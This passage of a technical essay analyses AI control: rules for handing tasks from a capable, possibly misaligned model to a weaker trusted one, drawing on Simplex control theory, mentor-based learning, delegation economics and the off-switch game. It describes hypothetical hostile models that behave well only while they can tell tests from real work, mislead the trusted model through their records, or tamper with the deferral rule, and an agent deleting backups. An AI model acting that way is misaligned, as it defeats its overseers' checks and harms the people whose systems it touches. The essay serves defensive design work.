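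The researchers tested the approach on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts. Each expert began with two categories it always got right and gradually shifted to others, while its availability also changed. The system mostly consulted experts on articles they could classify, and its accuracy rose during the shift. The researchers used a different update method from the one in their proofs, so the experiment does not test the regret bounds.

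Exploration is a larger obstacle when the options include a model that may do harm. In the version with the $T^{2/3}$ bound, the chance of a random choice, $\gamma_t$, is $t^{-1/3}$ after the first few rounds, so the rule would make about 15,000 random choices in the first million tasks. With two models, the capable one would receive about half of those tasks. If a tenth of its share are sensitive, it would handle about 750 tasks that the rule would otherwise have given to the trusted model. At the rates in the worked example, it would commit about seven more harmful acts on them than the trusted model would have. A company could run the random choices in a sandbox, where deleting a database would do no harm, but the capable model's behavior there may differ from its behavior on real tasks.

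## Handing over in the middle of a task

An agent that moves a company's database to a new server may take a hundred steps, and each step changes the situation it faces at the next. A rule that chooses between the capable model and the trusted one at every step therefore has to compare how well each would do the next step and also ensure that the trusted model could still cope if it had to take over later.

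### How a long task differs from a single answer

Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Real mistakes are rarely independent, because one can put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where another is more likely. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an irreversible action early in a task limits later corrections, so its harm includes everything that follows from it.

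A developer can always delete the last few steps from an agent's context, the text it works from. But only some of the agent's effects on the world are reversible (*Revisable by Design*, 2026). *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state has to exist, the agent needs permission to write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last requirement even if the agent can delete the message.

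Undoing an action can also do harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the original text but erased what someone else had since added. In another, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added later. The later a rule triggers the handover, the more of other people's work may depend on what the agent did.

Few agent designs allow for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back an agent's decisions or their effects. Methods for reversing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, were rarer still.

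### Taking over another model's work

The trusted model also inherits files, plans and half-finished changes. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured how well a weaker model copes with this. They switched models partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points and counting only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

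| Who did the work | Claude Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Switch, with the full record of earlier steps | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Switch, with the stronger model's summary | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Switch, with the weaker model's own summary of the record | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Switch, with the edited files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |

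The weaker model did better when it continued the stronger one's work than when it did the whole task alone. Much of the benefit came from the record of earlier steps. When the weaker model had only the edited files, it took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as it did with the stronger model's summary.

If the reason for handing over is doubt about the capable model's alignment, its record could mislead the trusted model as well as help it. Asking the trusted model to write its own summary doesn't solve this, because it has to read the record first. Withholding the record lowered performance by about five percentage points in these tests, which may be acceptable for a sensitive task. But the trusted model would still have to deal with whatever the capable model had put in the files.

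A real handover could easily go worse than these experiments, because Ganz and colleagues switched models at points fixed in advance, while a deferral rule switches when something looks wrong. Results also depend on what work remains. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements gradually, Haiku kept only 31% of Opus's advantage, compared with 50% on the coding tasks, because it had to do the decisive last part itself.

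Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, trained a rule to decide when a cheap model should pass an unfinished task to a stronger one. With this rule, the models solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 137 when the switch came at a fixed step. But switching slightly earlier or later could work just as well. Timing may matter more when the model taking over is weaker, especially if the next command would delete the only backup.

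### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a well-developed method for switching in time. In "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, which has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

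In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow one known to be correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not change them. If it finishes in time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list.

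This works because the answer is easy to check and the items are still there if the fast program fails. With an aircraft, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, and the aircraft keeps moving. Sha's solution is to allow a command, even a doubtful one, as long as the simple controller could still keep the system stable afterwards. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its main controller is new and complex, but the aircraft should stay within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller is based on control laws used in the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years.

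*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety limits. A state is *recoverable* if the simple controller can start from it and keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car heading for a wall at high speed from one metre away is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

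Suppose a robot cart is heading for a wall at 10 m/s, and the simple controller can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 10 metres, so the state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. But the switch can act only every half second, and in that time the complex controller could accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The cart would travel 5.25 metres and reach 11 m/s, and braking from that speed takes another 12.1 metres. The switch should therefore hand over if the wall is less than 17.35 metres away. In general, the complex controller can keep control for another interval of length $\Delta$ only if

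$$d \geq v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2b},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed, $a$ the greatest acceleration and $b$ the braking rate. If the switch can see the exact command, it can be less cautious. A command to hold the current speed is safe from 15 metres.

A switch that checked only for a collision in the next half second would not trigger until the wall was 5.25 metres away, when it would be too late to brake.

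*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the same kind of test for more complicated systems. The simple controller takes over if one more interval under the complex controller could lead to an inadmissible state, either during that interval or after a switch at its end. Under this rule, a system that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one. For some systems, the recoverable states form an ellipsoid, $x^{\top}Px < 1$, so checking a state takes very little computation.

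The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller's goal, so it would hold even if that goal were to crash the cart. This makes the approach attractive for a model whose alignment is in doubt. But Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that connects the two, and that the simple controller runs on time. For an AI agent, this means that the capable model must not be able to edit the deferral rule, remove the trusted model's permissions, or delay the trusted model until it is too late.

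The simple controller doesn't have to finish the job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. A trusted model could have a similarly limited job, such as restoring a backup and calling an engineer. It might do this well even if it couldn't have completed the migration.

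### Returning control

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that the original Simplex design leaves the simple controller in charge permanently after a switch. After a neural network has produced a potentially unsafe command, the paper's own design can return control to the network and retrain it.

If the complex controller got control back as soon as the state was recoverable, the system might switch back and forth constantly. A stricter condition for returning control avoids this. For example, if the cart has slowed to 5 m/s, the switch takes control from the complex controller when the wall is within 6.35 metres. It could wait to return control until the complex controller would be safe for two seconds, which requires the wall to be at least 22.1 metres away.

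A true Simplex system can safely return control even to a controller that has just tried to crash the cart, because the switch will stop the next attempt too. There is no such guarantee for a coding agent that has just tried to delete a database. The attempt is a reason to expect another, which the rule might miss, so restoring the database is not enough to justify giving the capable model control again.

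### Simplex for learned controllers and language models

Engineers already use this design with learned controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a mobile robot whose main controller learned by imitation. The system calculates the recoverable region for the current context while the robot is moving, and can choose between several safe controllers. A larger region gives the learned controller more freedom. The robot stayed safe even when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

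Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, extended the idea to language-model agents. They start with a number $\ell(s)$ that measures how far state $s$ is from failure, then define the value of a situation $z$ as

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\geq 0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a way of acting and $s_t$ is the state $t$ steps later. This is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does everything possible to avoid it. The situation is recoverable if $V(z)$ is at least zero.

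One of their tests used a shopping agent that had to get its basket below $50 before checkout, with a limited number of removals. Suppose the basket contains items costing $40, $40, $20 and $10, and the agent can remove two more. The situation is recoverable, because removing both $40 items leaves $30. If the agent removes the $10 item first, its last removal can only bring the total down to $60. A monitor that looks only one step ahead would approve removing the $10 item, because that brings the total closer to the budget.

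The definition of $V$ assumes the best possible recovery, but a deferral rule depends on what the trusted model would really do. In the shopping test, Llama-3.1-8B removed cheap items and left the expensive ones. If it were the trusted model, the basket would not be recoverable even with two removals left.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate this value and to take over when necessary. In a driving simulation, they compared it with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired that monitor with a backup driver that reached its goal safely 81.9% of the time when it drove the whole way. The pair did not do substantially better than the unprotected agents, because the monitor handed control to the backup driver too late. A trusted model's score on complete tasks therefore isn't enough to show that it can take over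 safely partway through one.

ReGuard intervened earlier and had the highest success rate of the systems compared. But it overestimated its ability to recover, and identified only 56% of the actions it could not have recovered from.

### When nobody can compute the recoverable region

Pandya and colleagues needed simulators that showed what each action would lead to, but nobody has a reliable simulator of a company's servers, employees and customers. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt ideas like Simplex to language-model agents as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted model and an independent check, but states that it does not inherit Simplex's guarantees.

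Without a recoverable region, we can't prove that a state that is safe now will lead to a safe state after the next step. The rule can also only be used to estimate the last safe moment for a handover, and a late handover may be worthless. The trusted model adds more uncertainty because, unlike the simple controller, it is only believed to be safe.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. The method prevented collisions between simulated F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. An agent could use a similar check before each risky step. The trusted model would write a recovery plan, and the system would test it on a copy of the database. But a plan that works on the copy could still fail on the live database,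 where customers keep placing orders.

Designers can also test recovery by pausing the capable model at many points in a sandbox and having the trusted model take over from each. About 300 recoveries from one kind of state, without a failure, would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% (the $3/n$ rule). That rate is an average over the states tested, so it doesn't show where recovery stops being possible.

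It may be easier to make the region larger. If the capable model cannot delete a recent backup, and the trusted model has permission to restore it, the trusted model can undo many mistakes. At PocketOS, the agent was able to delete the backups, so the last chance to hand over was just before the deletion. If the backups had been protected, a later handover could still have saved most of the data.

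### Asking a mentor for help

An agent that can't tell which states are recoverable can at least ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this is enough. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance that the agent avoids a catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened so far. Its chance of avoiding one throughout the task is

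$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

The agent never observes these chances. It learns only by asking a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor is certain to avoid one. The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn.

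Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, built an agent that also earns a high reward. At each step, it works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its record of earlier requests for situations in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If one of them is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current situation, the agent takes the action. It also asks the mentor at random now and then, to keep learning.
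4. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to the record.

This *familiarity test* applies to the action as well as the situation. If the mentor always archived a certain kind of folder, the agent still has to ask before deleting one, even if it has seen many like it.

The test relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking it in a similar one raises the chance of catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations, for some constant $L$. With $L=2$ and a distance limit of $\varepsilon=0.001$, a familiar but wrong action adds at most 0.2 percentage points. The total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the expected number of wrong proposals, and the learning algorithm keeps that number small.

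### What the mentor guarantee covers

The 2025 paper guarantees that, as the number of steps $T$ grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. In this comparison, the agent and the mentor start from the same state, and each faces the consequences of its own actions. Some earlier definitions of regret compared them only in the situations the agent reached, so an agent that had deleted a database could still do well by making the best of what was left.

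The guarantee about reward is relative to the mentor's competence. If the trusted model acts as mentor and has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, an agent that copied it perfectly would have zero regret but a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe within 1,000 steps. The guarantee that the agent will ask the mentor less often doesn't depend on the mentor's competence, so an agent with a poor mentor will also become self-sufficient.

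This is a serious limitation when the mentor is the weaker model. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, which a company could achieve by using the mentor alone. Plaut and colleagues mention an exception that Kosoy proved in 2019. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can approach the best possible performance. But that result assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world.

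The other assumptions are also demanding, because the agent must observe everything relevant about its situation and measure distances between situations perfectly. Commands for a test database and a live one can differ by a single word, but the measure has to place them far apart. If the capable model supplied the measure, it could make a dangerous situation look familiar.

Progress can also be extremely slow. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds on both total regret and the number of requests grow as

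$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With $n=1$, this is about 32,000 in a million steps. With $n=10$, it is about 530,000, and reducing the rate to a tenth would take $10^{22}$ times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could improve this considerably, since the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

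### Stopping at the first disagreement

*Learning When to Stop* starts with existing data and needs no distance measure. It is about an agent that learned a job by imitating an expert and must then do it in a changed environment, for example after a company moves to a new cloud provider. The agent's developers have records of the expert's actions in the old environment, but they know only which states the expert passed through in the new one.

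The method, SeqRejectron, adapts PQ learning to sequences. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and the simplest version assumes that policies involve no randomness:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions.
2. Choose one of them to act.
3. Use the records from the new environment to choose a small set of the others as *validators*.
4. Let the chosen policy act until a validator would do something different, then stop.

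One of the candidate policies is the expert's, but nobody knows which. The algorithm chooses validators so that, whichever candidate is the expert's, at least one validator will usually disagree before the acting policy departs from the expert's. Until that departure, the agent has done exactly what the expert would have done.

Let $m$ be the number of records from the old environment, $n$ the number from the new one and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. The designer chooses a tolerance $\eta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and ignoring a small computational error,

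$$P(\text{stops in the old environment}) \leq \frac{Z}{m}, \qquad \text{regret} \leq C_{\max}\left(\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}} + \frac{3Z}{n}\right),$$

$$\text{where}\quad Z = \big(\lceil\log_2(5/\delta)\rceil\lceil 2/\eta\rceil + 1\big)\log|\Pi| + \log(5/\delta).$$

Here regret is the extra cost the agent incurs in the new environment before it stops, and $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a task. With 1,000 candidates, $\delta=5\%$, $\eta=0.02$ and a million records of each type, the agent stops on at most 0.5% of tasks in the old environment, and its regret is at most 4.8% of $C_{\max}$. With 100,000 records of each type and $\eta=0.05$, these limits rise to 1.9% and 15%.

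These limits depend on the number of steps in a task only through $C_{\max}$ and the number of candidates. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would need far more data for long tasks. But as with Rejectron, the agent might stop on nearly every task after a large change.

Language models usually choose their actions with some randomness, so a single disagreement may mean little. A second version of SeqRejectron adds up small differences between the policies' probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a budget. If there are two possible actions, and one policy chooses the first 90% of the time while another chooses it 80% of the time, each step adds about 0.01 to the total. A budget of 0.1 would last about ten steps.

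The researchers tested an approximate version in five simulated environments, with an expert taking over whenever the agent stopped. The table shows how much of the gap between the agent alone and the expert this closed.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Handovers in the old environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
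| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

In four of the five environments, stopping when enough similarly trained policies disagreed with the agent worked about as well as SeqRejectron's method of choosing validators. Whether the validators could disagree with the agent in the new environment mattered more than how they were chosen. In BipedalWalker, validators that were near copies of the agent closed only 16% of the gap. A trusted model from the same developer as the capable model might also be too similar to it to be a good validator.

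### Stopping is not always safe

SeqRejectron's main guarantee covers only what happens before the agent stops, so it treats stopping as safe. Stopping may be safe for an agent drafting a report. But an agent that stops after deleting an old table and before creating its replacement leaves a broken database, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens next.

A low failure rate can be misleading. In Pandya and colleagues' driving tests, a monitor that ended the simulation when it detected danger had the lowest failure rate, but no more successful journeys than the unprotected agents. In a real car approaching an obstacle, something would still have to steer or brake after the monitor detected the danger.

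A second version of the guarantee in *Learning When to Stop* covers losses over the whole task, including those after the handover. It assumes that the expert can take over at any time without loss, which a trusted model may be unable to do. Even real experts sometimes failed in the experiments. When a single shove at the start disturbed the walking robot, the handover recovered none of the lost performance, because the later states looked familiar. In one version of Space Invaders, a late handover did worse than leaving the original agent in control.

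A designer can avoid some of these failures by choosing in advance where handovers may happen. Before a migration, the rule could check that the trusted model can restore the old table. It could then require the capable model to switch tables in a single operation that either finishes or has no effect, so the trusted model never has to take over halfway through.

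## Deciding when the capable model's alignment is unknown

The harm-weighted rule compares two harm rates, so a designer must estimate both. The capable model's rate may be impossible to estimate if that model is misaligned but behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage. The designer then has to choose between a more knowledgeable model whose goals may differ from the designer's and a less knowledgeable one with no goals of its own.

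### A biased model against an ignorant one

Suppose the right action is a setting $\theta$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the loss from any other setting is the square of its distance from $\theta$. The capable model knows $\theta$ but chooses $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias. Its loss is therefore always $b^2$.

The trusted model has no bias, but it knows only which half $\theta$ lies in. Its best choice is the middle of that half, 0.25 or 0.75. Its average loss is the variance of a number spread evenly over an interval of length 1/2:

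$$\frac{(1/2)^2}{12} = \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.021.$$

The capable model is the better choice only if its bias is below $\sqrt{1/48}$, or about 0.144, in either direction. If the trusted model's information showed which quarter $\theta$ lies in, this limit would fall to 0.072.

Usually nobody knows $b$ exactly. If the designer's beliefs about it have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the capable model's expected loss is

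$$E[b^2] = m^2 + s^2.$$

If the bias has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected loss is $0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325$, so the designer should hand the case to the weaker model. If the designer were sure that the bias was 0.1, the loss would be only 0.01 and the capable model should keep the case.

A small chance of a large bias can also reverse the decision. If there is a 95% chance that the capable model has no bias and a 5% chance that its bias is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.0245. That is high enough that the designer should hand control to the weaker model, even though the capable one is probably unbiased.

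A designer who expects a bias of 0.1 could try subtracting 0.1 from every setting. That would leave only the variance, 0.0225, which is still slightly worse than the trusted model's loss. The subtraction also works only if the capable model doesn't anticipate it. A model that aims for $\theta + 0.1$ and expects the deduction will choose $\theta + 0.2$.

### Delegation when the bias is known

Economists have studied a similar choice in companies, where a principal, such as a chief executive, decides how much to leave to a better-informed agent, such as a division manager. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

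In their model, the principal learns which project is best for her with probability $E$, and the agent learns which is best for him with probability $e$. Her best project earns $B$, and his earns her $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ measures how well their interests match. If she keeps formal authority, her expected profit before the cost of gathering information is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

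When she knows nothing, she approves whatever the agent proposes, because choosing for herself would probably be worse. With $E = 20\%$ and $e = 90\%$, the agent's choice goes ahead 72% of the time, even though she could overrule him every time. Overwork and urgent deadlines increase this share by leaving her less time to investigate. A trusted model that can veto the capable model's actions could likewise end up approving most of them if it can't understand them.

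Approving everything makes sense for this principal because Aghion and Tirole assume that $\alpha$ is known and positive, so the agent's choice benefits her on average. But $\alpha$ could be negative for a model that might be hostile, and the trusted model should then refuse proposals it doesn't understand. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that an employee has more reason to look for good projects if his boss can't overrule him. This argument is also weaker for AI, because the capable model in the example above already knows the right setting.

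A principal could instead ask the agent for advice and make the decision herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that letting the agent decide is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent who only gives advice has a reason to exaggerate, like the model that expects a deduction. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, as it may well be with a possibly hostile model.

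When the bias is known, a designer can do better than choosing one model or the other. Suppose the capable model is biased upward. The trusted model identifies the half that contains $\theta$, and the capable model may choose any setting in that half except the top $b$. If $\theta$ is near the top of the half, this limit pulls the choice back towards the right setting. For biases up to 0.25, the average loss is $b^2 - \tfrac{8}{3}b^3$.

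| Bias | Capable model alone | Trusted model alone | Capable model within the trusted model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0208 | 0.0022 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0208 | 0.0073 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0208 | 0.0135 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0208 | 0.0187 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |

At a bias of 0.15, the combination loses about a third less than the trusted model alone, even though the designer would reject the capable model if the choice were only between the two models. This method requires the trusted model to be right about the half and the designer to know the direction and size of the bias.

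### Accuracy, alignment and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the principal knows the agent's bias. The principal is uncertain how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and which decisions and options it has access to, which the paper calls its *reach*.

They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values, and ask when she should be willing to let it make any decision at all. An earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues gives the answer. She must *totally trust* the agent, which means that for any quantity $X$ and any threshold $t$,

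$$E_{\text{principal}}\big[X \mid E_{\text{agent}}(X) \geq t\big] \geq t.$$

If she learns that the agent expects a project to earn at least $1 million, she must then expect it to earn at least $1 million too. The same must hold for every quantity that could matter to a decision.

The condition becomes far stricter if values may differ too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the principal is willing to delegate every decision, then on learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, she must agree with every strict preference it has between two actions, except where she is indifferent. This is because if she and the agent would rank two actions differently in some situation, there is a possible decision in which only that choice matters. She would do better to make that decision herself, so she can't be willing to delegate everything.

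For example, a coding agent might care slightly more about speed than the company does. On most tasks, it would choose what the company would have chosen. But for one database migration, it would prefer a fast script to a slower one that makes an extra backup. That migration is enough to rule out delegating every possible task to the agent. If the company keeps migrations away from the agent, it may lose nothing from the difference in values.

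Even when an agent's beliefs are clearly inaccurate, they can be harmless if the decisions are narrow enough. In one of the paper's examples, a principal thinks rain is 50% likely and must accept or reject a bet on it. Her agent always reports either 60% or 40%. She believes it is badly underconfident, so that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. Whatever the price of the bet, she does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding herself. But if the bet costs 90 cents and pays $1, the agent will turn it down at 60%, while she would accept if she knew the agent's estimate.

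An agent's reach, meaning the options open to it, can matter more than its accuracy or alignment. In another example, Alice can open any of three boxes, and Bob can open any of those three or two better ones. They have the same beliefs, and both open a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. If each is offered one of their boxes at random, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.9. Alice would gain by letting Bob act for her even if he were misaligned and kept 1 for himself each time.

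Greater reach can also make an agent more dangerous, as it did at PocketOS. Reach is probably the easiest of the three factors for a designer to control, because a designer can remove a permission without knowing the model's goals.

### Can a designer form usable beliefs?

A principal can use the framework to decide how to act on her beliefs about the agent, but she needs another way to form those beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from experience. In simulations, a principal who repeatedly chose between acting and delegating, and tracked the results, moved towards the better option. They accept that learning this way becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Estimating the 1% harm rate from the earlier worked example to within about a third would take roughly 1,000 sensitive tasks, during which the company would suffer about ten harmful acts.

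Testing in a sandbox avoids the damage, but its value depends on how often a hostile model would fail a test. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is hostile, and the model then passes 1,000 tests that an aligned model would always pass. If a hostile model would fail one test in 100, the designer can practically rule out hostility. If it would fail one in 10,000, the probability would fall only from 10% to 9.1%. If it could recognise every test and behave well, the probability would stay at 10% however many tests it passed.

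One answer is to disguise the tests. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues in which the AI never learns whether a task is real. If the AI's memory is imperfect and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either eventually reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection. Both outcomes are good for the principal, but in the second, the AI will keep behaving well only as long as it can't tell tests from real work.

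People's sense of when they need help may also be unreliable. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people who use decision-support systems mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore AI advice when it would help most. He recommends committing in advance to defer to the AI. It also makes sense to set a deferral rule in advance, so that an operator doesn't override it because a task looks easy. But committing to follow the capable model in every case would be a mistake if that model might be hostile.

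The designer's beliefs don't have to be precise. A designer who puts the standard deviation of the bias somewhere between 0.15 and 0.3 should hand over control anywhere in that range. The decision is hard when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, which could be common with a possibly hostile model.

### A model that is either helpful or hostile

Fudenberg and Liang look for ways to limit the damage without first finding out whether the AI is hostile. In their example, a designer decides which patients should receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0.

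Suppose historical data show that 40% of patients need the treatment. The designer gives the AI one more fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Only the AI knows how this fact relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports the share of each group that needs treatment, and the designer treats any group where the reported share is at least half.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and a helpful AI reports this. The designer treats them all and gains 0.4 per patient in the population.

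In the worst case, the groups are the same but the AI is hostile. It claims that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the historical data, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6.

A less informative fact would limit this damage. Suppose it separates just under 20% of patients from the rest. The AI can no longer claim that half of the larger group need treatment, because that would put the overall share above 40%. It can influence only the treatment of the smaller group, so the designer gains or loses at most about 0.2.

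The table gives the average result for three levels of suspicion, assuming the best case if the AI is helpful and the worst if it is hostile.

| Chance that the AI is hostile | Full information | Limited information | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

The designer should give full information if the chance of hostility is below one-third, limited information if it is between one-third and one-half, and none if it is higher. Limited information is useful because it prevents the AI from telling its most damaging lie.

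When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, that lie is impossible anyway. If 30% need treatment and the designer will accept wrongly treating at most 10% of patients, the AI should get a fact that singles out only 10% of patients. This cuts the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion, so the break-even chance of hostility stays at 50%. The limit controls how much can go wrong, but it doesn't make a suspect model more worth consulting.

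The 50% figure comes from assuming that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If it did 50 times as much harm, the break-even chance of hostility would fall to about 2%. Someone who uses an agent near a live database is probably closer to this second case.

### Limits that block more harm than benefit

A limit improves the odds if it prevents more harm than useful work. The example with the setting $\theta$ shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the capable model is either perfect or hostile, and a hostile model always picks the worst setting from 0 to 1. The hostile model's average loss is 7/12, or about 0.58. The designer should then hand control to the weaker model if the chance of hostility is above 1/28, or about 3.6%.

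If the capable model can choose only within the half that the trusted model names, a perfect model still loses nothing, because the right setting is always in that half. A hostile model's average loss falls to 7/48, or about 0.15, because the trusted model can rule out the worst settings even though it doesn't know the right one. The break-even chance rises to 1/7, or about 14%.

Fudenberg and Liang reach a similar result by letting the designer choose how much a fact could reveal. For example, a symptom might prove that a patient needs treatment, but never that the patient doesn't. If a hostile AI misuses such a fact, some of the patients it picks will still need the treatment. When 30% of patients need it, consulting the AI can then be worthwhile up to a 71% chance of hostility, instead of 50%. But the benefit is small, and at a 60% chance of hostility the best choice gains only about 0.7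 per 100 patients.

Protecting backups from a coding agent is a limit of the same kind, because it prevents a lot of damage while blocking very little useful work. Giving the agent fewer tasks reduces both damage and useful work.

These results assume a single decision and an AI that is either completely aligned or completely hostile. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to future work. Their AI also only gives advice, whereas an agent that runs commands could ignore the designer's choices unless something outside the agent enforces them.

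### Whether the capable model would hand over by itself

The decision would be much easier if the capable model could judge when it should give up control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to let a human stop it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. The action is worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know $U$.

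If the human approves the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. A rejection is useful information, since it means the action would have done harm. In a deferral system, the trusted model could take the human's role.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Stuart Russell's example of a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Suppose the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time and then gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. A more confident robot might put the value between −10 and 90. Booking straight away is then worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5, so the robot gains almost nothing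 by deferring.

That small margin disappears quickly if the robot sometimes gets the wrong answer because Alice makes a mistake or the robot mishears her. The table shows the value of asking when a fixed share of answers are wrong.

| Share of wrong answers | Unsure robot (booking is worth 10) | Confident robot (booking is worth 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 38.5 |
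| 20% | 12.8 | 32.3 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 24.1 |

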